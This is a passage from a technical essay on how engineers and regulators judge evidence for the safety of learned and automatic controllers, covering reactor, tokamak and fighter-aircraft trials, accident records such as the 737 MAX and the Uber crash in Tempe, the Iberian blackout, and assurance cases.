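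A conventional limit also stopped the rods from moving faster than 0.125 millimetres per second, regardless of the network's commands. At that speed, a rod moves about 0.006 millimetres between decisions and takes 27 minutes to travel 20 centimetres. How fast an AI makes decisions matters less for safety than how fast those decisions can change the plant. Here, the network issued commands far too often for anyone to check each one, but its mistakes would have built up slowly enough for a monitor, and perhaps an operator, to catch them.

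Before using reinforcement learning, the New Mexico team trained networks for the same task on recorded startups. These networks predicted rod positions very accurately on test data, but when they controlled the simulated reactor, one stalled at 6.37 megawatts, and others reached 10 megawatts but raised the power too quickly. A small error in rod position changes the power, temperature and flow, so the network's next inputs differ from anything in its training data, and its next error may be larger. Reinforcement learning avoided this because each network's training included the conditions that its own errors produced. High accuracy on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a network can control a plant.

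El-Genk and Schriener did 25 training runs, the first five for troubleshooting. Only six runs produced networks that could complete the startup, for a total of 13 networks. The simulated sensors had no noise, which makes the task easier than it would be in a real plant.

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated the 22-megawatt Holos-Quad reactor, which adjusts its power by turning eight drums that absorb neutrons on one side. Once a second, the AI controller set the drums' speed, up to half a degree per second, to follow changing power demand. The baseline was the standard industrial control formula, which has three constants. The researchers trained the neural networks and tuned the formula on the same 200-second demand sequence, then tested both on other sequences.

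| Test | Standard formula | One network turning all drums together | One network per drum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds, sharp changes | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 200 seconds, down to 30% power | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 seconds | 0.0064 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

(Average error, as a percentage of full power.)

The single network beat the formula on both short tests, but on the long one its average error was 40 times larger. Over several hours, a reactor builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and the controller has to compensate. The networks had trained for only 200 seconds at a time, so they had never had to do this. Tunkle and colleagues consider an error below 1% acceptable, and note that the formula also had the largest momentary error in the long test. When they added noise to the power readings, the networks coped better. Still, a reactor spends far more time on long, steady runs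 than on sudden ramps, so the long test is closer to normal operation.

Two other networks did much worse. One controlled all eight drums separately and turned some of them in opposing directions. On the long test, several drums reached the end of their range, and the average error rose to 2.22%. The other lost points in training for moving the drums unevenly, but it never learned to move them together and failed early in the long test.

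In a real core, uneven drums would also heat some parts more than others. The simulator could not show this because it treats the whole core as a single point. A controller could therefore score well in the simulator while doing something that would damage fuel in a real reactor.

The University of Michigan's announcement, *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control*, says the machine-learning approach "outcompetes the industry standard", but the long test contradicts this. The announcement also says the technique needs extensive validation in more realistic conditions before anyone uses it.

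Engineers could also keep the standard formula and let a learned controller add to its commands. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID control* (2025) examined failures of the learned part. The combined controller performed well when the learned signal disappeared, and less well when the signal stuck at a fixed value. In both cases, the standard formula kept the plant stable and eventually returned it to a steady state. This seems a more plausible first step for an existing power plant than replacing the formula, because the plant never depends on the network alone.

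### Fusion machines

Learned controllers have advanced furthest on tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that use magnets to confine a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so nobody has expected a person to control it.

In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in the Swiss tokamak TCV. The network had trained entirely in a simulator. It set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held single plasmas in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. A conventional controller created each plasma before the network took over.

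Two years later, a Princeton-led team used a learned controller on DIII-D, an American tokamak, to avoid tearing modes. These are instabilities in which magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which can let the plasma escape. A neural network predicted them up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and the controller adjusted the plasma's heating and shape to keep the predicted risk low.

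These were separate demonstrations, each built for one purpose. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) describes PACMAN, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's attempt to combine such models in one system. Several learned models make predictions from measurements of the plasma, and a controller turns those predictions into commands. The cycle repeats about every 20 milliseconds. On DIII-D, PACMAN took complete control of the six gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. It also adjusted the plasma's density and rotation.

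In one experiment, a model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds before it began. Conventional controllers can detect the mode only after it has started, when performance may already be suffering. The warning leaves time for ten cycles of PACMAN, but the drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, so only another machine could act on it in time. The warning's usefulness also depends on how often the model gives false alarms, for which *Nuclear News* has no figure.

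PACMAN's main safeguard is the minimum and maximum values that users set for its commands. Like the fixed limits on the tank, these can't stop a command that is within range but sent at the wrong moment. The article doesn't mention whether any command ever reached the limits.

One of the developers praises the system for letting researchers add or replace a model without changing the rest. This makes experiments easier, but it also makes the system harder to verify because the models share their outputs. An error in a new model can spread to parts of the system that nobody changed, and tests of the old combination may no longer apply.

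The most detailed figures come from a Chinese machine, the EXL-50U. A tall plasma tends to drift up or down, faster and faster, until it hits the wall. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained in a simulator to prevent this by setting the voltage of one control coil. The researchers froze the network and let it take over for short periods in more than ten discharges (runs of the machine). The machine's usual controller was in charge the rest of the time.

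For seven discharges, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under the usual controller, which uses the standard formula, with the first 100 milliseconds under the network. In most discharges, both controllers kept the plasma within about 1 to 5 millimetres of its target on average. The network used less voltage in all seven. The comparison is fair because each pair of measurements comes from the same plasma at nearly the same moment, but it covers only 0.7 seconds of AI control in total.

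In one discharge, the network kept control while the operators reduced the current in the plasma. The plasma then drifted from its target and oscillated more, because it no longer behaved like the one in the simulator. The motion grew large after the takeover had ended, a period that Xing and colleagues exclude from their claim of stable control. They think handling such changes will require a more robust controller or one that updates its model of the plasma as it runs. Most tokamaks still use the standard formula or a close variant for this job.

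### Why a tokamak can afford to fail

Researchers can try such controllers because losing a plasma is routine in their experiments. In an earlier EXL-50U campaign, 95 of 251 discharges (38%) ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. A power station could not operate with a failure rate that high. The main cause of the disruptions was the vertical drift that the network is meant to prevent.

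When control fails in a tokamak, the plasma touches the wall and cools, the fusion reactions stop by themselves, and the researchers prepare the next discharge. A fission reactor, however, still needs cooling after a shutdown. Its fuel contains a large amount of radioactive material, so a control failure followed by a cooling failure can harm people far from the plant.

Disruptions can damage a tokamak, though. Xing and colleagues warn that a plasma that moves vertically out of control can put severe electromagnetic loads on the machine and threaten its structure. Larger machines store more energy in the plasma, so a future fusion power plant will be able to tolerate far fewer disruptions than today's experiments. Operators at JET, a large European tokamak, had already cut the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4% by improving how they ran the machine. An AI controller's success on a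 small tokamak is therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform in a fusion power plant than it may seem, and weaker still for a fission reactor.

### Fighter aircraft

Engineers can't treat a loss of control as routine on an aircraft with people on board, so the aircraft needs more protection. In December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying learned controllers on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. In September 2023, the AI chose and flew the manoeuvres in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

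Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has automatic limits that disconnect an experimental controller and return control to the pilot, a form of run-time assurance. DARPA's statement covers only the pilots' switch, so it doesn't show how often the automatic limits disconnected the AI.

The automatic protection matters because the safety pilots sometimes had very little time to react. DARPA gave the closest distance between the aircraft as about 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. If they had been flying straight at each other at that combined speed, they would have met in just over a second. Even a skilled pilot who is already watching will not react fast enough to be the only protection. A safety pilot is more useful when the aircraft is at a safe height and distance, because the pilot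 then has time to notice a strange manoeuvre and recover from it.

Over the 21 flights of the test campaign up to September 2023, engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Fast revision is a good way to develop a controller, but the flights did not all test the same version, so they are weaker evidence about the final one.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while the AI flew it. This showed that he trusted the aircraft and its safety pilot, but added only one flight to the evidence. A year later, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. Over three flights, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. The opponent on the third flight was a real aircraft. A safety pilot was again on board.

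### What a clean record is worth

One successful trial is enough to show that something is feasible. The trials on TCV, EXL-50U and the X-62A showed that, for some tasks, a network trained in a simulator can work on a real machine and compute its answers in time. Engineers could reasonably have doubted both beforehand. PUR-1 showed that a reactor can accept power adjustments from remote software, at least through a weak auxiliary rod.

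The arithmetic of failure-free tests also applies to trials, so a few successful trials cannot rule out rare failures. If a controller completes ten takeovers without a failure, its chance of failing in each could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. For 21 flights without a failure, the limit is 13%. Both figures assume that the controller stayed the same and that the trials resembled later use, which are generous assumptions for both trials. A controller with a real failure rate of 1% per use would very probably pass either trial.

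Trials also tend to avoid the conditions in which failures are most likely. Researchers choose when the AI takes over, and they usually pick a calm period with every sensor working. On EXL-50U, one takeover continued for an extra tenth of a second into a more difficult phase, where control got worse. The long test of the eight-drum reactor ran for several extra simulated hours. Both runs revealed more than another short success would have, because they exposed the controllers to situations missing from their training.

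Trial reports would be much more useful if they recorded how often the monitor acted. A monitor that had to correct an AI 50 times in 100 hours has had 50 real tests, though the AI isn't ready to fly alone. If the monitor never acted, it remains unproven, whether the AI was good or the trial was easy. Developers can test the monitor by deliberately introducing a fault, as Jäger and colleagues did when they reversed their robot's steering. A team could do the same on a tokamak or, at a safe height, on an aircraft.

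PUR-1 is less suitable for such a test than it looks. The separate rod can barely change the reactor's power, which makes it safe to try almost any controller there, but the rod may also be too weak to bring the reactor near a trip. The protection system would then not have to act, however badly the AI behaved. In all of these trials, the AI acted as a control system. None tested a learned model as a protection system, which must stay idle for years and then shut a machine down correctly the first time.

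## Service records and accident reports of automatic safety systems

AI controllers have run for little time in trials, but some older automatic safety systems have been in service for decades. These systems act, or tell a pilot to act, before anyone could review the decision. Few of them learned their behaviour from data, so their histories are mostly evidence about handing fast decisions to machines rather than about neural networks.

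| System | Task | How its behaviour was set |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pulls a fighter up before it hits the ground | Conventional rules |
| TCAS | Tells airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | Conventional rules |
| ACAS X | The same task, as TCAS's successor | Optimised offline |
| Power-grid relays | Disconnect faulty lines and equipment | Conventional rules |
| MCAS (Boeing 737 MAX) | Pushes the aircraft's nose down | Conventional rules |
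| Uber's test car | Drives on city streets | Partly learned |
| Overvoltage protection (Spanish power plants) | Disconnects a plant when the voltage is too high | Conventional rules |

### A fighter that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system, constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only when the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground.

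Suppose an F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright and about another 140 metres to pull up, the recovery has to start about 240 metres above the ground, 2.4 seconds before the aircraft would crash. Drivers took longer than that, 2.72 seconds on average, to take over from a self-driving car.

The system is designed to act late because acting earlier would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which operates the US Air Force's fighters, states that the system should activate only when needed to avoid a ground collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the programme's manager as saying that in one early case, during a steep attack on a ground target, it acted "at the very last possible second". Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

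The Air Force began fitting the system to its main F-16 fleet in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. In one 2016 case the pilot had lost consciousness, so the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system. Saves are harder to confirm when the pilot was conscious and might still have pulled up.

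Neither count comes with the number of flight hours, unwanted activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. If the equipped aircraft had flown a hypothetical 1.5 million hours, 12 saves would mean about one demand per 125,000 hours. Even if the system had never missed a demand, 12 successes would be compatible with a failure probability as high as 22% per demand, at 95% confidence.

The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. Showing a 98% success rate from service records alone would take about 149 demands without a failure, or more than a century at roughly one save a year. The 98% figure must therefore come from other evidence, such as analysis of past crashes.

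Still, this is a good record for a system that takes control from a pilot. Its task is also unusually suitable for automation, because the ground doesn't move, engineers understand the pull-up well, and a computer can calculate how long it is safe to wait. The same monitor could guard an AI pilot. However, an AI might get into dives that people avoid, so the record with human pilots would not show how often the system would fail with an AI.

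### Collision avoidance in airliners

Airliners have carried TCAS since around 1990. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before then, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. It is designed on the assumption that the pilots begin to respond within about five seconds. Unlike Auto GCAS, TCAS usually depends on a person to carry out the maneuver.

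Airlines make more than 30 million flights in a normal year, and mid-air collisions between airliners have become extremely rare. The collision avoidance system TCAS is not the only reason, because air traffic controllers keep most aircraft well apart before it has to act. TCAS was not needed on most flights without a collision, so counting flights greatly overstates how often the system has been shown to work.

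Three collisions happened in conditions where TCAS could not help. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead obeyed a controller who told them to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Over Brazil in 2006, a business jet's transponder was not transmitting, so TCAS on both aircraft lacked the signals it needed, and 154 people died. Near Washington in January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet, killing 67 people. TCAS does not issue climb or descend instructions that close to the ground, partly because descending there would be dangerous.

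In each case, the system depended on something outside its own logic: pilots who followed its instructions, a working transponder or enough height. Engineers can verify the logic completely without learning how often these conditions aren't met. After Überlingen, regulators clarified that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it, and engineers improved how the software reverses an instruction when one crew doesn't follow it. The service record therefore covers several versions of both the software and the rules for using it.

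ACAS X has a much shorter service history than TCAS. It takes its advice from a table that an optimisation program computed in advance. TCAS's decades of experience don't transfer to it, because the two systems can give different advice in the same encounter. Showing from service alone that ACAS X causes fewer than one collision in 100 million flights would require 300 million flights in which it caused none. Those flights would take about ten years even if every airliner in the world used it.

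### Relays on the power grid

Relays provide far more data, because faults on power lines are common. A relay measures quantities such as current and voltage, and opens circuit breakers when it detects a fault, for example a short circuit caused by lightning.

North American grid companies report every misoperation of their protection systems. Misoperations include failing to act, acting too slowly and acting when there was no need. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection systems operated. WECC, the body responsible for grid reliability in western North America, gives a rate of 4.55% for 2024 in its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), the lowest in five years. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3%. *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*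 (Bernhagen) gives a rate of nearly 6% for central North America in 2024 and projects a similar rate for 2025.

These rates are surprisingly high for equipment with such a long history, but they don't measure the probability of failure on demand, because most reported misoperations are unnecessary trips. If only a tenth of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips, they would be about 0.4% of operations. The grid can also tolerate many unnecessary trips, because power usually has another route, whereas a reactor needs cooling after each one.

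The misoperation rate can also change with the total number of operations, even if the relays work no better or worse. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers much of the Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic regions of the United States, reports higher rates in autumn and winter, when lightning and vegetation cause fewer faults. For example, 50 misoperations give a rate of 4.2% if there are 1,200 operations and 6.3% if there are 800. For the same reason, the highest-voltage lines in the region had rates from about 12% to around 30% but few misoperations in total. Lines at 138 kilovolts had the most misoperations, but their annual rate was between 4.4% and 9.7%.

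The region's total fell from 277 misoperations in 2016 to 133 in 2024. ReliabilityFirst credits part of the improvement to quarterly reviews in which engineers from different companies examine each other's cases. The causes from 2020 to 2024 were mixed:

| Type of cause | Share of misoperations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 44% | Failed relays, communication faults |
| People | 39% | Wrong settings, design errors, mistakes left after maintenance |
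| Unknown or other | 17% | No fault found |

In western North America, incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in 2024, while relay failures caused 14%. ReliabilityFirst also describes workers leaving test switches open or entering settings into the wrong relay. The region's riskiest misoperation of 2024 began with such a mistake, which stopped the protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault.

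A neural network can pass every test and proof and still fail if somebody loads the wrong version or connects the wrong sensor. Engineers therefore need to test the installed equipment as well as the network. ReliabilityFirst says that companies often restore power quickly without thoroughly diagnosing a misoperation, and then it happens again.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, a software function that pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS followed simple rules, all of which engineers could read.

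The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS could push the nose down for almost ten seconds at a time. When the pilots used their switches to raise the nose again, MCAS waited five seconds and, because the false reading persisted, started again. It did this more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

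Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots as the backup. It assumed that they would recognise and counteract the unwanted movement within about four seconds, and that repeated activations would be no worse than one because pilots would correct each of them. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

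Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the simulator tests behind those assumptions had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to pick out the stabiliser problem from several others.

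Boeing might have caught this with a more realistic test, in which it simulated a false reading from one sensor in a full simulator, left every resulting alarm on, and timed ordinary airline crews. Comparing the two sensors would also have exposed the false reading. The revised MCAS compares them and stays off if they disagree by too much. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but that doesn't matter here, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

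Changes to MCAS during development increased the risk. An early version moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and required a high g-force before it acted. Boeing later extended MCAS to slower flight, dropped the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. American regulators did not fully understand the new version when they approved the aircraft. The 737's decades of service provided no evidence about MCAS because earlier 737 airliners did not have it.

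### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo on which Uber had installed its own automated driving system. Developers of such systems commonly use machine learning to recognise objects, so this case comes closer to the AI controllers discussed above than the others do. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car did:

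| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It treats her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
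| 1.2 s | It predicts that she will be fully in the car's path and that steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, which happened at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

The software had difficulty recognising the woman, and this led to a collision because of rules that people had written. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no rule for predicting that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Either a better classifier or software that kept the position history of objects it could not identify might have prevented the collision.

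Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

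Removing the delay before braking would, by itself, have helped only modestly, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that immediate braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35 under that limit, and to between 20 and 25 under the higher limit that Uber adopted later. To avoid the collision by its own braking, the car needed to predict the pedestrian's path earlier.

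Uber expected its operator to make up for such failures. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one the previous autumn. It also rarely checked the videos of operators at work, even though it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules.

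The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in automated mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on.

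Uber trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalkers, and operators regularly met real jaywalkers during tests. Uber could have tested the automated system against such a dummy at night, with an operator who did nothing. That test could have revealed both the poor prediction and the lack of hard braking beforehand.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal and involved thousands of automatic devices. None of the protection systems that drove it used machine learning. The grid's voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb less of it when they carry less power, so the voltage rises.

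About half an hour before the blackout, the grid began to oscillate. Operators had several minutes to respond and followed an established procedure. They reconnected lines and reduced exports to France, which stopped the oscillations. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that these measures also raised the voltage by reducing the load on the lines. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits, but then it began to climb and power plants began to disconnect.

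| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller ones producing 208 disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing another 928 megawatts |
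| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the blackout is complete |

Most of the plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further for the plants that remained. A device that protects one plant by disconnecting it can endanger the grid if many such devices act at once, and testing each device on its own would not reveal this.

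Spain's rules required plants to stay connected up to at least 435 kilovolts on the main grid, and the voltage remained below that until 12:33:18. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, states that many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some plants tripped instantly, without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief voltage rise. Like the relay records, this is evidence that wrong settings can make sound equipment operate incorrectly.

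The operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactor capacity was already connected at 12:32. But Spanish operators had to decide on and switch each reactor manually, and the first large trip came less than a minute after the voltage began to climb. Bialek notes that about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically.

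Automatic load shedding worked as designed. It disconnects customers to rebalance the grid when the frequency falls, which usually means there is too little generation. But it raised the voltage further, because the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Simulations suggest that blocking it would not have saved the grid, but that larger reserves of equipment to absorb reactive power could have.

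Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, said the circumstances far exceeded the N-1 criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any one component. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the grid was well prepared, because the criterion covers losses one at a time, and high voltage is a common cause that can disconnect many plants together. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in the answer, since Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into it and several power companies in April 2026.

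Grid companies might have discovered the danger by comparing the actual protection settings at each plant with the rules and simulating a fast rise in voltage with those settings. The European panel now recommends verifying the settings, automating the reactors and investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. It also found that the causes closely resembled those of an earlier incident in south-eastern Europe in 2024.

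The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* also concludes from the measures taken against the oscillations that established procedures can have unintended effects as a grid changes. More time would not necessarily have helped the operators if they had followed a procedure written before the grid changed.

### What records miss

A service record usually combines several versions of a system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS had already saved four pilots in 2016, while engineers were still testing fixes to it. Fixes normally improve a system, but a later version can be more dangerous, as happened with MCAS. If a thousand hours of service are divided among ten versions, or ten retrainings of a network, only a hundred of those hours may be evidence about the current one.

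Near misses often go unrecorded, or the reports omit important details. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, but their maintenance report did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know what they faced. A full report of that flight would have been better evidence than another thousand uneventful flights.

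Redundancy can also hide failures. North American misoperation statistics treat all the protection on a line or generator as one system, so if one relay fails and a duplicate clears the fault, nobody has to report a misoperation. The hidden failure matters if the duplicate later fails too. Reported cases may also be incomplete, as ReliabilityFirst finds that companies sometimes forget to update a report after they discover the cause. After the Iberian blackout, investigators could not establish why most of the plants in the third group of trips had disconnected. Modern Power Systems reports that this group lost about 930 megawatts of generation, or perhaps more than 1,100.

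A long record may also contain no example of a rare condition. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls that day's overvoltage blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Decades without such a blackout were weak evidence that one would not happen on a grid where solar and wind had recently replaced much of the equipment that used to control the voltage. Engineers need to ask whether the conditions that produced a good record still hold.

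### Why an accident report cannot give a failure rate

A single accident can disprove a claim that something always happens. The Lion Air crash showed that trained pilots would not always stop MCAS in time. But estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times the system faced similar conditions, including the times when nothing went wrong. Accident investigators seldom have this number, because they start with a case that ended badly.

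The Tempe crash is unusual because the NTSB gives some data on how much the cars had been driven. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times without a fatal collision. At 95% confidence, that record was compatible with a fatal collision rate of up to about one in 17,000 trips, or one in 190,000 miles. American drivers had roughly one fatal event in 92 million miles, so the record was far too short to show that Uber's cars were as safe.

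One fatal collision in 50,000 trips gives a 95% range for the true rate of about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million trips. Even this range is unreliable, because it assumes the same software and conditions on every trip. The route also attracted attention only because somebody died there, which makes the rate look higher than it would if researchers had picked a route in advance.

The 737 MAX shows how hard it is to forecast crashes from a single accident. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came within five months, when the fleet was still a small fraction of its planned size. The estimate was probably too low, but one more crash isn't enough evidence to tell by how much.

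Accident reports can also make a contributing cause look more decisive than it was. Phone use made a collision more likely but not inevitable, since other Uber operators had used their phones without killing anyone. To measure how much it raised the risk, researchers would have to compare operators' behaviour on trips with and without accidents. Investigators did not need that comparison to establish how this crash happened.

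Engineers can turn an accident into a test for later systems. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the new version handled that case, but much weaker evidence about a person who crosses at a different angle or a mistake that has not yet caused an accident.

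## What regulators and standards accept as sufficient evidence

A regulator deciding whether a plant may use an AI controller has to weigh test results, proofs, monitor designs, trial reports and service records together, because each leaves gaps that another may fill. Engineers combine them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

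### How an assurance case joins evidence

An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as that a tank will not overflow. Engineers break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, for example a record of the inlet valve closing in 4 seconds. They also write down how the evidence supports the claim. A test on a new valve supports a claim about a ten-year-old one only if somebody explains why the valve will not slow down with age.

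ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on workshops in which regulators and nuclear companies built mock assurance cases for possible AI systems. Each case had three main claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them initially, and it will continue to meet them. Hazard analysis can support the first claim, tests and proofs can support the second, and monitoring and change control can support the third. All three claims have to be true, so the doubts about each add up. An assessor who is 95% confident in each claim may be only 85% confident in all three.

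Two pieces of evidence for the same claim can reduce doubt, but only if they would be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a test and a proof each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both are misleading is only 1%. But if both rely on the same model of the plant, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, the remaining doubt is at least 5%.

Small doubts matter a great deal when the target is strict. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and knows nothing about how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case, it then always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is

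0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 100. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright published this argument in 2007. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the 1 in 10,000. This is too pessimistic for a system that has passed thousands of realistic tests, since a system that always fails would not have passed any. But it explains why "we are nearly certain" can be a weak basis for a very low failure rate. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) lists the effect of such doubt as a topic that still needs research for AI.

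### The UK's two-part test

British inspectors expect two separate lines of argument for any safety system that depends on software (Parkes, 2022, *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*). The first, *production excellence*, means showing that the developers worked well at every stage, from the initial specification to the finished system. The second, *independent confidence-building measures*, consists of checks by other people, using methods the developers did not use.

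Guerra divides production excellence into three parts: design practice that follows accepted standards, a modern quality management system, and tests of every function. For a digital version of the reactor's pressure channel, the developers could trace the trip setpoint to particular lines of code and test each function. A separate team could then analyse the code with different tools and run its own random tests, so a mistake would reach the plant only if both groups missed it.

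ONR's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains the test to inspectors. It has no technical changes from the previous issue, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

Production excellence is hard to show for a trained network. Adelard points out that AI development is still experimental, so few accepted standards exist, and any that a regulator adopted could soon be out of date. Good practice also helps less than usual, because each stage of conventional development is a chance to find faults from the stage before, whereas training turns data into weights in one step. Engineers also can't test every function if nobody can list the functions.

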